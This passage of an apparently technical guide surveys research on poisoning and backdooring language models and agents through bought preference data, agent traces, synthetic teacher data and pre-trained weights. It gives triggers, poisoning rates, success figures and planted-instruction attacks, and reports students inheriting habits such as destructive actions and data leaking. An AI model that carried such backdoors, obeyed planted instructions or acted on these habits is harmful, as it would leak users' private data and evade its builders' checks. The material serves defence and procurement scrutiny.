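Pathmanathan and colleagues, however, found the influential examples by first training a model on the complete clean dataset. An outside rater has neither the dataset nor the model. The rater would also need to know the buyer's base model, because the most influential examples for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models tested. A rater who can't put a trigger into the requests is much weaker. They found that, without a trigger, reversing a carefully chosen 25% of the preferences had about as much effect as reversing 50% at random.

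The choice of base model can matter more than any of this. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of a preference dataset so that the preferred answers to requests containing a trigger mentioned a particular brand or political subject, then trained 22 models on it. The trigger raised the frequency of these mentions by less than 1 percentage point on average in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were not reliably safer. The attack involves rewriting answers, which a person hired to write data could do but a person hired only to rate it could not.

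The weakest attacker in this line of work is an ordinary user who can only type requests and vote on the replies. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, had such a user prompt a model so that it sometimes produced a false statement, then vote for that statement whenever it appeared. With 100 of these votes among 10,000 honest ones, the model picked false financial news over the truth in 73% of two-way multiple-choice questions, up from 34%. When asked open questions about the false news or an invented animal, however, the model mostly answered as it had before the attack. Even with 5,000 poisoned votes out of 10,000, one test produced false answers only 16% of the time. But after 200 poisoned votes in 2,000, the model wrote an insecure code pattern in 60% of open-ended programming answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model favour something it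 can already do than to teach it a new fact.

Theory gives some support to the view that preference data is hard to poison. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a result that the number of preference pairs an attacker must add is proportional to the size of the dataset. Hillel and colleagues, however, found that the number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. They think this is because honest votes mostly concern other subjects and so don't counteract the poisoned ones.

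So preference data does look harder to poison for someone who only ranks answers, but much less so for a supplier who also writes the requests or the answers. Checking the rankings isn't a complete defence. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), a paper on models that handle both images and text, the attacker leaves every preference correct and slightly alters the images. On one task, this worked better than reversing the preferences.

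### Buying traces for an agent

A firm that trains an agent may buy traces instead of dialogues. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), a study from ServiceNow Research, considers an attacker who poses as a provider of such traces. The attacker knows the format of the agent's observations and the list of actions the agent can take, but not the agent's weights or the details of the training run. A buyer can hardly keep the format and the action list secret, since many agent frameworks publish them and a provider couldn't make usable traces without them.

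The researchers tried this in two settings. In the first, an agent serves a shop's customers by calling software tools. They fine-tuned it on 4,000 clean traces plus a varying share of poisoned ones, and tested it on 115 new tasks. In the second, an agent operates websites. They trained it on about 45,000 recorded steps and tested it on 165 tasks. In the poisoned traces, the trigger appears in a tool's output or in the code of a web page, and the agent's next action sends private information to an outside server. For the website agent, they kept the clean original of each altered step, so the training data also showed normal behaviour on the same page without the trigger.

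The backdoor worked in both settings. In the shop, 100 poisoned traces were enough for a 97% attack success rate. The backdoored agents completed about as many tasks as agents trained on clean data.

Agents also make it easier to deliver the trigger. The attacker doesn't need to be a customer of the shop or have an account with the firm. Posting content on a page that the agent will visit may be enough, and the trigger can be in a part of the page that people don't see. If the firm gives its agent no means of sending data to outside addresses, this attack won't work, but Boisvert and colleagues list others that would still be possible, such as deleting data or changing permissions.

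### Choices open to the buyer

If the firm splits its order of 20,000 dialogues among four vendors, each provides 5,000. That limits how much one dishonest vendor can poison, and it leaves the firm with other data if it has to throw a batch away. It doesn't stop the attack, because 100 poisoned examples are still a small part of 5,000. In Nguyen and colleagues' attack, the attacker was one supplier among several, and the honest suppliers' images didn't cancel the trigger because they didn't contain it. The four vendors also may not be independent, since they may hire the same freelancers.

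Giving each vendor only some types of task may help. In their second experiment, Wan and colleagues kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied the number of tasks they spread them over. When the examples were spread over 36 tasks, the trigger name lowered scores on unseen tasks by 43 to 46 points. When they were all in two tasks, the drop was 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points that inserting the same name caused in a clean model. The experiment didn't test dividing work among vendors, and a vendor confined to refund dialogues could still poison how the model handles refunds, which might be its only goal.

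**Overlapping labels.** The firm can have three people label each item and take the majority. How much this helps depends on how often honest people agree. Suppose 50 raters, one of them dishonest, judge 10,000 pairs of answers. With one rating per pair, the dishonest rater decides 200 pairs. With three, each rater sees 600 pairs, and the dishonest rater wins the vote whenever at least one of the other two picks the worse answer by mistake. That happens on about 59 pairs if honest raters are right 95% of the time, but on about 263 if they are right only 75% of the time, which is more than the 200 decided with single ratings.

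Overlapping labels therefore protect clear cases much better than close ones, and many preference comparisons are close. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56% of the time. Wu also found that with 30% of the labels reversed, a reward model lost nearly all its signal if the reversals fell on the closest pairs, but kept most of it if they fell on the clearest. Overlapping labels do nothing against clean-label poison.

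**Separating writers and raters.** Rando and Tramèr's attack relied on the same person inserting the trigger and reversing the preference. They suggest in a footnote that one person could write the request and another rank the answers. They didn't test this, but the logic is sound and the extra cost should be small. If two of 50 workers conspire and the firm assigns the ranking at random, the accomplice will rank the answers to about one in 49 of the writer's requests. This protects the firm against a dishonest vendor only if the firm assigns the work itself.

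Staff should write a test set without the vendor's help, so that it contains none of the vendor's poison, and keep it private. Testing on this set will catch careless work and general sabotage but, like any test on ordinary inputs, will miss most backdoors.

Testing has a better chance of catching a labeller, who can only use patterns that already occur in the data. The firm could write a few hundred test questions that mention its main products and competitors, and score the model separately for each name. If the model does much worse on one name than on the others, the firm should check who labelled the examples that contain it. These questions would still miss an invented string of characters.

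## Accepting data produced by a model or an agent

The refund agent's 25,000 training examples include 4,000 traces from a teacher model. Dixit (2026) notes in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* that developers use synthetic data, meaning examples generated by a model, because it is cheap to make and easy to control. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, list uses for it at almost every stage of building a language model and cite studies in which it improved reasoning and instruction-following. Some builders also use it in place of private records. With traces, a builder can train a cheap model on the work of an expensive one.

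Since the teacher writes these examples, an attacker has to work through the teacher or through whoever runs it.

| Position | What it controls | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher or host of the teacher | How the teacher responds to any request | Every request, if it hosts the teacher; otherwise none | The choice of requests |
| Seller of finished synthetic data | The teacher's instructions, the requests and the filtering | The whole dataset | The buyer's training settings, and often its base model |
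| Owner of a web page or tool that the teacher uses | Some of the text the teacher reads during a task | The usual format of traces and the usual list of actions | Access to the dataset, and any assurance that the teacher will visit the page or obey the text |

### What a backdoored teacher passes on

The firm might, in good faith, use a teacher that its publisher has backdoored. Liang and colleagues tested a version of this by training teachers on poisoned data, asking them ordinary questions, and counting how many answers contained the attacker's content. The attacks worked well on the teachers, even at low poisoning rates. But fewer than 0.1% of the answers contained that content, so a student trained on them would probably learn nothing from it.

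The attacker had no control over the questions. A teacher poisoned to praise one politician does so when a question mentions that politician, and few questions do. Liang and colleagues checked four combinations of poisoned topic and public question set, with between 160,800 and 3.2 million questions in each set. At most 0.24% of the questions related to the topic, and in one case the share rounded to zero. At 0.24%, about ten of the firm's 4,000 practice tasks would touch on the topic. Liang and colleagues argue that poisoning the teacher more heavily, even at a rate of 40%, wouldn't help the attacker because it wouldn't change the buyer's questions. They then found a way to poison a teacher so that the poison spreads through its answers to unrelated questions, so the low share of related questions limits the older attacks but doesn't guarantee protection against newer ones.

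*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports much the same about earlier backdoors, which mostly failed to pass from teacher to student. It attributes this to the triggers, which rarely occur in the data that builders use for this kind of training. The paper also describes new backdoors that do pass to the student. To use them, an attacker had to be able to alter the teacher's weights and know the general subject area of the data the buyer would use. A firm reveals that subject area if it publicly announces that it is training a refund agent.

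An attacker who supplies the training inputs as well as the teacher model doesn't have to guess which inputs the buyer will use. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) considers a publisher who releases a backdoored teacher, and buyers who use it to train students on either public text or data the publisher also provides. A very small number of the training inputs contain the trigger. The firm can make this attack harder by writing its own training inputs or getting them from someone unconnected with the teacher.

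None of this protects a firm that buys a finished synthetic dataset, because the seller has chosen both the questions and the teacher.

### Subliminal learning

In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, any poison that reached the data was visible there. In subliminal learning, however, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud and co-authors first described the effect in 2025. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher to love owls, then ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format, then fine-tune a student on the remaining sequences, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often says "owl".

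In the original work, traits passed from teacher to student mainly when both started from the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes the effect as most consistent in that case, but notes that a broad enough range of questions can transfer a trait between different models.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied two openly available models. It found that the teacher's instruction acts much like adding one fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while working on an input. This suggests how the trait might pass to the student. The added vector slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. Training pushes the student to write the same numbers, and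 a student with the same starting weights can easily do so by learning the same shift in its activations. That shift remains when someone asks the student about animals. In a model with different starting weights, the shift that best reproduces the number sequences may have no connection with owls.

The effect also depends on how the buyer trains. Many builders fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which are cheaper than adjusting every weight. In place of a free change to a table of weights W, the builder trains two thin tables, B and A, and adds their product:

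new W = W + B × A

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, training all of it means adjusting 16 million numbers. With a rank-1 adapter, where B has one column and A has one row, the builder trains only 8,000. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that had been told to love cats. A student with all its weights trained named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 adapter.

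Feng and colleagues found that a student picked up more stray habits under several kinds of restriction, including penalties that keep its weights close to those of the base model. They suspect that a preference for cats is a simple change to a model, and that restrictions steer training towards simple changes and away from memorising individual sequences. More data had a similar effect. With 500,000 different sequences, even the student whose weights could all change acquired a strong preference for cats.

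A supplier may truthfully report that a student model trained on its data behaved normally, but that test covers only one way of training. A firm that trains on the data with a cheaper method might get a different result. The firm can lower the risk by choosing a teacher and a base model from different families.

### Phantom Transfer

Builders are unlikely to buy number sequences, but *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to the kind of data they do buy. The attack also worked when the teacher and student models came from different companies.

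The researchers started with Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions such as "explain what an API is". They told a teacher model, either Google's Gemma 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to answer these briefly and with a positive attitude towards one of four subjects, which were Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns for the subject. Another language model, given a description of the attack, read each remaining answer three times, and the researchers deleted any in which it saw the slightest favour towards the subject. What was left looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. For comparison, they made a clean control set with the same requests but asked only for short answers.

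They fine-tuned four student models, two from OpenAI and one each from Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and asked each about its favourites in 50 wordings. Students trained on the control set almost never named the subject. GPT-4.1, trained on Gemma 3's answers with a random tenth left out, named Reagan 80% of the time, Catholicism 64%, the United Kingdom 50% and Stalin 33%.

The strength of the effect is hard to predict. In another test, with 20,000 examples again generated by Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of its answers but Catholicism in 12%. Google's Gemma 4 named Reagan in 6% and Catholicism in 38%, so coming from the same company as the teacher didn't make a student more susceptible. GPT-4.1 failed as a teacher for the Stalin dataset, perhaps because it wouldn't adopt the attitude. When the researchers tried 30 public figures as subjects, many of the datasets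 worked, and they worked for more subjects on larger students.

More open-ended requests transferred much more of the preference. The researchers had a model rate how open-ended each request was, then built datasets of 5,000 examples meant to pass on a preference for Catholicism. The student named Catholicism more than half the time when trained on the most open-ended requests, but less than 20% of the time when trained on moderately open-ended ones. The teacher has plenty of room to express a preference in a story, but none when converting 15°C to Fahrenheit. A buyer with time to investigate only part of a synthetic dataset should probably start with the stories, opinions and advice.

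Draganov and colleagues also made a conditional version, in which the student favoured a religion mainly when the question mentioned a particular politician. To do this, they had the teacher rewrite the requests as well as the answers and poisoned half of the 50,000 examples, which only someone who produces the whole dataset could do.

The same is true of the main experiments, where every example came from the instructed teacher. The attack weakens as the poisoned share of the dataset falls, and the refund firm's traces make up only 16% of its training set. The tests also measured fondness for a person, a country or a religion. This is relevant to someone who wants a model to recommend a brand, but very different from making an agent send refunds to a stranger. All the datasets taught short answers, and Draganov and colleagues didn't test datasets with other goals, such as better code.

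Neither the filters they tried nor rewriting every answer with another model reliably stopped the transfer. Feng and colleagues report that follow-up studies found faint traces of the preference in the data, which people and language models can often identify by reading. The pro-British teacher, for example, included "bin liners" in a list of things people forget to buy for a party. The strictest filter caught that answer. Fainter signs of the same kind could explain why the preference transfers between model families, since most models have learned from the web which phrases sound British.

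### Habits and biases that survive filtering

For the refund agent, inheriting a bad habit matters more than inheriting a favourite country. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether an agent can inherit a tendency to delete things. They trained a teacher on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right answer, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks such as reading files or producing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word from a long list that included "remove" and "erase", and trained a student on the rest. Then they gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or take a milder step.

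With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as both teacher and student, the student chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Much of this gap arose because students had learned from the plans to act at once instead of looking around first. Even students of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%. Dang and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the agent could look things up without penalty and its actions took effect. They compared the student with one whose teacher had learned the same 150 tasks with each destructive tool swapped for a reversible one. The biased student chose a destructive action first 24.9% of the time and the comparison student 4.9%, a 20-point difference that the training format can't explain.

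Repeated runs gave very different results. In the ambiguous-task test, three training runs of the same design produced rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. When a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student, the average rate rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three students finished with a lower rate than it started with. In a more realistic test with real shell commands, the unwanted setting appeared in 2 of 26 tasks, and Dang and colleagues don't base their claim on that result.

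They also trained a teacher to destroy things only when a trigger phrase was present. Its students didn't inherit the behaviour at all. This fits the earlier evidence that backdoors transfer poorly from teacher to student, though this teacher had learned the conditional behaviour only weakly. When a task explicitly said not to delete something, nearly all the students still complied at least 97% of the time.

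Filtering may have helped pass on the habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, depending on the run, but hardly any from the comparison teachers. The remaining plans were an unusual selection, so the student may have learned from which tasks were missing, even if each plan was harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, since larger models passed on the habit when the filter removed little. Still, the share of examples a supplier discarded is informative and easy to ask for.

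In Dixit's study, fine-tuning made a model leak confidential information more often, although nobody had set out to plant that behaviour. Dixit had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write about 1,000 traces in which an agent sometimes did harmful things, such as shutting down another program to free up computing time. Dixit then fine-tuned a 70-billion-weight Llama model on the traces and gave it a chance to leak confidential information in a role-play. It did so 24.9% of the time, compared with 4.6% before fine-tuning. When Dixit removed every harmful step from the traces before training, the rate was still 24.6%.

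Training on traces that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start gave 15.5%. About 11 of the 20 extra points therefore came with harmless synthetic traces, and the other nine seem to come from having asked the teacher for misbehaviour. The choice of teacher also mattered a little, as harmless traces for the same tasks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, gave 11.0%. These results come from one student model and one scenario, and the fine-tuned models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests. Even so, a firm that generates its own traces could have this problem without any attacker.

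In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to pass social prejudice from a teacher model to student models. They first weakened the teacher's safety training with about 6,000 examples of reckless advice on extreme sports. Then they instructed it to assume a stereotype, such as that poor people are lazy, while it wrote stories, code or solutions to maths problems. They removed every answer that mentioned the stereotyped group, even indirectly, and fine-tuned the students on the rest.

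The test asked questions with too little information to answer, such as who probably planted a bomb, where the only right answer is "unknown". The score is

bias = (tendency to choose the stereotyped answer) × (share of questions answered wrongly) × 100

A model that gets 40% of the questions wrong, with a tendency of 0.5 towards the stereotype, scores 20. After training on the stories, the average score over four stereotypes rose by 25.2 points for a Llama model, 19.5 for a Mistral model and 16.4 for an OLMo model. After training on code, it rose by 15.8, 2.5 and 5.5 points respectively. As in Phantom Transfer, the effect was larger with the freer form of writing, which here was the stories.

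For these figures, Cho and colleagues measured each student after every pass through the data and reported the worst result, so a buyer who stops training at a different point may see a smaller effect. The Mistral and OLMo students also learned from teachers built on their own base models, which probably helped the attack. The attacker must control both the teacher's weights and its instructions, so the attack mainly threatens buyers of finished datasets.

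### Poisoning the pages and tools that a teacher meets

An attacker with no access to the teacher or the dataset can still try environment poisoning. Boisvert and colleagues planted instructions in the environment. If the teacher follows them, the trace contains the planted text followed by the harmful action. A student trained on that trace becomes more likely to take the same action when it encounters the same text.

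They tested this with the shop agent and the web agent from their work on bought traces, and the harmful action was again to send private information to an outside server. In the shop, the attacker controlled one of the tools and planted text in its output, which poisoned 200 of 4,000 examples. On the web, the planted text was in the pages' code, and 1,242 of 54,000 examples were poisoned.

The web data had already passed two checks. One language model inferred a possible goal from the teacher's actions, and another judged whether the actions made sense for that goal. The researchers kept only the traces with high scores, but enough poisoned traces got through for the attack to work. The refund firm's check is weaker because its program tests only whether the teacher completed the task, and a teacher can complete a refund while also leaking the customer's address.

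Boisvert and colleagues measured how often the student obeyed the planted text before and after fine-tuning.

| Setting | Poisoned examples | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop tools | 200 of 4,000 (5%) | 17% | 100% |
| Websites | 1,242 of 54,000 (2.3%) | 41% | 91.65% |

The student models' task success also rose, from about 23% to 44% for the shop agent and from under 1% to 16% for the web agent, so a builder who looked only at those figures would be pleased with the data.

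Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, this one has a lasting effect on the weights of a student model that the attacker may never have seen. Cleaning up the page or replacing the teacher does not make the student safer, and every copy of the student has the same weakness.

The attacker must still show the planted text to the student later, because that text is the trigger. Students sometimes obeyed it even before fine-tuning, so the poisoning strengthened an existing weakness more than it created a new one. The comparison also doesn't show how often the students would have obeyed after fine-tuning on clean traces alone. The increase still matters because an attacker can plan a fraud around an injection that always works, while one that fails five times in six is only a nuisance.

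How hard this is outside the laboratory depends on how often the teacher meets the attacker's text. The expected number of poisoned traces is

(traces in which the text appears) × (share in which the teacher obeys) × (share that pass the builder's checks)

If the teacher obeys half the time and 80% of the resulting traces pass, the text has to appear in 500 of the firm's 4,000 tasks to produce 200 poisoned traces. The owner of one web page among thousands is unlikely to reach that many tasks. The supplier of a payment tool that the teacher calls in every task could easily do so, as could someone who posts a review on a product page that all the tasks use. The firm should therefore rank pages and tools by how many traces each appears in, and inspect those near the top most closely. It can also run the teacher on saved copies of pages, which outsiders can't change, and give it invented customer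 records so that a successful injection during data collection doesn't leak real ones.

### What to ask the supplier

A seller of synthetic data should be able to name the exact teacher model and version. If the teacher is itself a fine-tuned model, the buyer needs to know who fine-tuned it and on what data, since Dang's and Cho's teachers were both ordinary models with a little extra training. The buyer should also check whether the teacher and the buyer's base model descend from the same model.

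The seller should give the buyer the full instructions that the teacher model received, including any that applied to every request. In Phantom Transfer, the attack consisted of one such instruction. The buyer should also ask who wrote the requests, what the filters looked for and what share of the output they removed. A seller that discarded two-thirds of the output should be able to explain why so much of it was unusable.

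For traces, the buyer needs a list of the sites and tools the teacher used, with dates and preferably saved copies, so that it can remove the affected traces if a site or tool turns out to have carried planted text.

A dishonest supplier can lie in reply to any of these questions, so the most useful thing to request is a control set, which lets the buyer run a test. The supplier generates it with the same teacher and the same requests but without the special instructions. The buyer then fine-tunes one student on each set, using the settings planned for the real model, and compares their behaviour. If Dixit's data had been for sale, a buyer who tested for leaking would have measured 24.6% in the student trained on the filtered traces and 15.5% in the one trained on the harmless traces.

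The comparison needs many trials. With 1,000 trials per student, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 2 percentage points between those two rates, so a 9-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 trials per student, chance would typically produce a difference of nearly 6 points, so the same gap could be luck. The buyer should also train each student more than once, because Dang's three runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%.

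A dishonest supplier could fake the control set by leaving the special instructions in place, which would give both students the same fault. If the teacher is publicly available, the buyer can avoid this by generating the control set itself. That still won't expose a fault in the teacher's own weights, because both sets come from the same teacher. To check for such a fault, the buyer can give the same requests to a teacher from an unrelated publisher and see whether the students differ.

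## Fine-tuning a pre-trained model from an outside source

The refund firm uses its 25,000 examples to fine-tune a model that someone else has already trained. The publisher set all of the model's original weights, but the firm decides which examples to train on, how long to train and which weights to update. A backdoor in the downloaded model is useful to the publisher only if it still works after fine-tuning.

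The dialogue vendor, by contrast, writes most of the examples the firm trains on, but it can't alter the base model, which may be sound.

| Position | What it controls | What it knows | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights publisher | Every starting weight | Its own model, and perhaps what buyers usually do with it | The buyer's examples, and any say in later training |
| Supplier of fine-tuning data | Some of the examples in the later training | The starting weights, if the base model is public and the buyer has named it | Any say in the starting weights or the training settings |
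| Author of web pages in the base model's pre-training data | A tiny share of the pre-training text | Usually nothing about either round of training | Access to the weights at any stage |

A publisher that offers a recommended fine-tuning dataset along with its model controls both the starting point and part of the later training. A buyer who accepts both the model and the dataset loses the benefit of separate suppliers.

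### Poison designed for a public base model

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, tested how much a data supplier gains from knowing the base model. Their attacker knew the model's weights but had not seen the training data and could not set any labels. The attacker tried to make the finished model misclassify one particular picture without altering that picture.

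In Shafahi and colleagues' experiment, the buyer took a public image model, froze every layer except the last, and trained the last layer to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. The attacker added one picture to make the model misclassify a target image, using the trick on frozen layers that Cinà and colleagues describe. If the target was a fish, the added picture looked like an ordinary dog and was correctly labeled, but the frozen layers produced nearly the same output for it and the target. The model misclassified the target in all 1,099 runs, each with a different target, with a median confidence of 99.6%. Its accuracy on the test set, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

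The frozen layers turn each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the last layer draws a boundary between the dog lists and the fish lists. The poisoned dog's list is very close to the target fish's, so when training moves the boundary to put the poisoned dog on the dog side, the fish ends up there too. The set-up favoured the attacker because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training pictures (1,801), so it could fit every picture, including the poisoned one. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible.

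In tests on a smaller network, the attack was much weaker when the buyer updated every layer. Training changed the early layers until they represented the poisoned picture like others of its own class, and the decision boundary hardly moved. The attacker needed about 50 poisoned pictures, prepared more elaborately, to reach success rates of up to 60%. Updating every layer therefore makes the attack harder but does not fully prevent it.

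A buyer could also keep the name of the base model from its data suppliers at no cost, but this may not be enough. Earlier work on clean-label attacks assumed that the attacker knew everything about the buyer's model, but Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, demonstrated poison that also works on image classifiers the attacker can't inspect. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) studies attacks on overall accuracy instead of single targets, which a buyer is more likely to notice in an ordinary test.

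None of these attacks needs a dishonest publisher, so a base model from a reputable company, with a valid signature, doesn't prevent them.

### BadNets and the dishonest trainer

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described two ways an attacker who trains the model might reach a customer.

In the first case, the customer outsources the whole training run and accepts the returned model if its accuracy on held-out examples meets a set threshold. The trainer can add or relabel training examples, change the training settings, or edit the weights by hand.

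The trainer must keep to the customer's description of the network, including the number and size of its layers. The simplest backdoor would be a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first, but the customer would see the extra parts. Gu and colleagues showed that training on poisoned examples can fit both the normal task and the backdoor into the weights of the one network the customer asked for. They began with handwritten digits and moved on to US traffic signs. Their traffic-sign model misread stop signs with stickers on them as speed-limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than 1%.

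In Gu and colleagues' second scenario, the customer downloads a pre-trained model from an online repository and adapts it to its own task. They took a backdoored model for US signs and retrained it to recognise Swedish ones. Retraining did not remove the backdoor, and the retrained model was 25% less accurate on average when the trigger was in the picture.

The original backdoor made the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs. The Swedish model had a different list of possible answers, so the attacker could no longer choose the wrong answer and could only make errors more likely. Gu and colleagues therefore count this second attack as a success whenever the adapted model's answer to a triggered input differs from the one a model without the backdoor would have given.

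The backdoor may have survived retraining because of how people adapt image models. According to the paper, the early layers detect edges and shapes that are useful for many tasks, so builders often keep them and retrain only the last few. If the early layers also respond to the trigger, that response remains in the adapted model.

Gu and colleagues also looked at how people obtained pre-trained models and found that an attacker could often have replaced a model with a backdoored one. Signatures on model files address this danger.

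### The same threat in language models

Researchers soon applied these attacks to text. Kurita, Michel and Neubig's *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models* (2020) was among the papers that used rare words and keywords as triggers, according to Zhan, Lyu and colleagues' *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026).

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues gave language models a backdoor that made them write insecure code, then trained them with rewards for helpful, honest and harmless answers. According to Zhan and colleagues, the backdoors stayed active, and one version of the model inserted flaws slightly more often after the safety training than before. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or the model getting better at coding.

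*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, reports that studies of the model supply chain have found the same persistence and that such backdoors can carry over between tasks.

### Why clean fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

A second loss, the backdoor loss, helps show how fine-tuning affects a backdoor. It is small when the model is likely to give the attacker's output on triggered inputs. The buyer can't calculate this loss because they don't know the trigger, but it still changes whenever the weights change.

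One step of clean fine-tuning changes the weights by −η × G<sub>clean</sub>, where G<sub>clean</sub> is the gradient of the loss on the buyer's examples and η is the step size. If the step is small, the change in the backdoor loss is approximately its own gradient, G<sub>backdoor</sub>, multiplied by that change in the weights. This gives the formula that Zhan and colleagues use:

backdoor loss after the step ≈ backdoor loss before − η × (G<sub>backdoor</sub> · G<sub>clean</sub>)

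The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is negative, the clean step weakens the backdoor, and if it is positive, the step strengthens it, even though the buyer's data is harmless. If the sum is close to zero, the backdoor stays about the same. Clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so training on it may barely change the weights that respond to the trigger.

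For example, take the earlier review classifier, which has one weight per word. Suppose a publisher releases a version in which "dreadful" has a weight of −4 and the trigger name has a weight of +6. As before, a review that contains both has a score of +2, and the classifier gives it an 88% probability of being positive. The backdoor loss is −ln(0.88), or about 0.127.

The buyer now fine-tunes the model on honest reviews that contain "dreadful" and are labeled "negative". The model already gives these reviews a 98.2% chance of being negative, so fine-tuning has little to correct.

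| Weight | Clean gradient | Backdoor gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dreadful" | 0.018 | −0.119 | −0.0021 |
| Trigger name | 0 | −0.119 | 0 |

The dot product is −0.0021. With a step size of 0.1, one step raises the backdoor loss by about 0.0002. The name doesn't occur in the buyer's data, so its weight never moves, and the whole effect comes from the weight of "dreadful" becoming slightly more negative. The buyer would need about 3,500 such steps before the model was at least as likely to call the triggered review negative as positive. Someone who knew the trigger would need only 15 steps, training on the same review with the name in it and the correct label.

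In a real network, the weights that produce the backdoor also produce the model's other behavior, so clean training can damage the backdoor by accident. Zhan and colleagues measured a scaled version of the dot product in three backdoored models before fine-tuning. It was negative in all three, so the formula predicted that clean training would weaken the backdoors, and the training did weaken them. But the formula describes only one small step, and the gradients change as training continues.

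The backdoor loss at the start of fine-tuning also matters, because the model keeps producing the attacker's output until that loss has risen a long way. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of one model in which the dot product was close to zero but the strength of the backdoor varied. After the same clean fine-tuning, the versions with the weakest backdoors still produced the attacker's output on 23% of triggered inputs, and those with the strongest did so on up to 95%.

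### Two experiments with very different results

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether a buyer's fine-tuning on clean data would remove an agent's backdoor. They started with the most heavily poisoned versions of the agents they had made by poisoning traces. They had poisoned half of the shop agent's training examples and a quarter of the web agent's. The backdoor again made the agent send private information to an outside server.

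The shop agent's attack success rate stayed above 90% on new airline tasks after fine-tuning on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Each set contained 70 traces from an airline's customer service, and the rest were general examples of using software tools. The web agent's rate stayed at 100% after fine-tuning on a clean version of the data it had originally learned from. Training a low-rank adapter on 500 or 1,000 clean examples also left the shop agent's rate at 100%. Task success improved at first, so a buyer would have seen fine-tuning working as intended.

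Zhan and colleagues got a very different result with coding agents. Their backdoor made the agent upload a file of credentials when it came across a particular code comment. The publisher knew the type of work the buyer's agent would do and the software it would run in, but not the buyer's data. After 3,000 updates on 5,000 clean traces of successful coding work, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion weights, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion.

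| | Boisvert and colleagues, shop agent | Zhan and colleagues, coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before clean fine-tuning | 100% | 100% |
| Clean examples | Up to 5,000, twice each | 5,000, about five times each |
| Updates to the weights | About 310 at most | 3,000 |
| Step size | 0.000001 | 0.00005 |
| Content of the clean data | Airline service and general tool use | The same kind of coding work as the backdoor data |
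| Attack success afterwards | Above 90% | 7–20% |

The two experiments differ most obviously in the amount of training. The maximum number of examples is the same, which makes the experiments look more alike than they are. Multiplying the number of updates by the step size roughly indicates how far training could move the weights, and by that measure Zhan and colleagues did about 480 times as much fine-tuning. The shop agent's backdoor may have lasted because the clean training changed the weights too little to remove it.

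The task probably mattered as well. Zhan and colleagues' clean traces showed the agent behaving correctly in situations much like those in which the backdoor operated, so the gradients from the clean and poisoned data probably involved many of the same weights. Airline conversations and general tool use have less in common with a shop. The web agent fits this explanation less well, since its clean data came from the same source as its poisoned data. Perhaps it had already learned the clean examples, so they produced only small gradients, like the honest reviews of the simple classifier.

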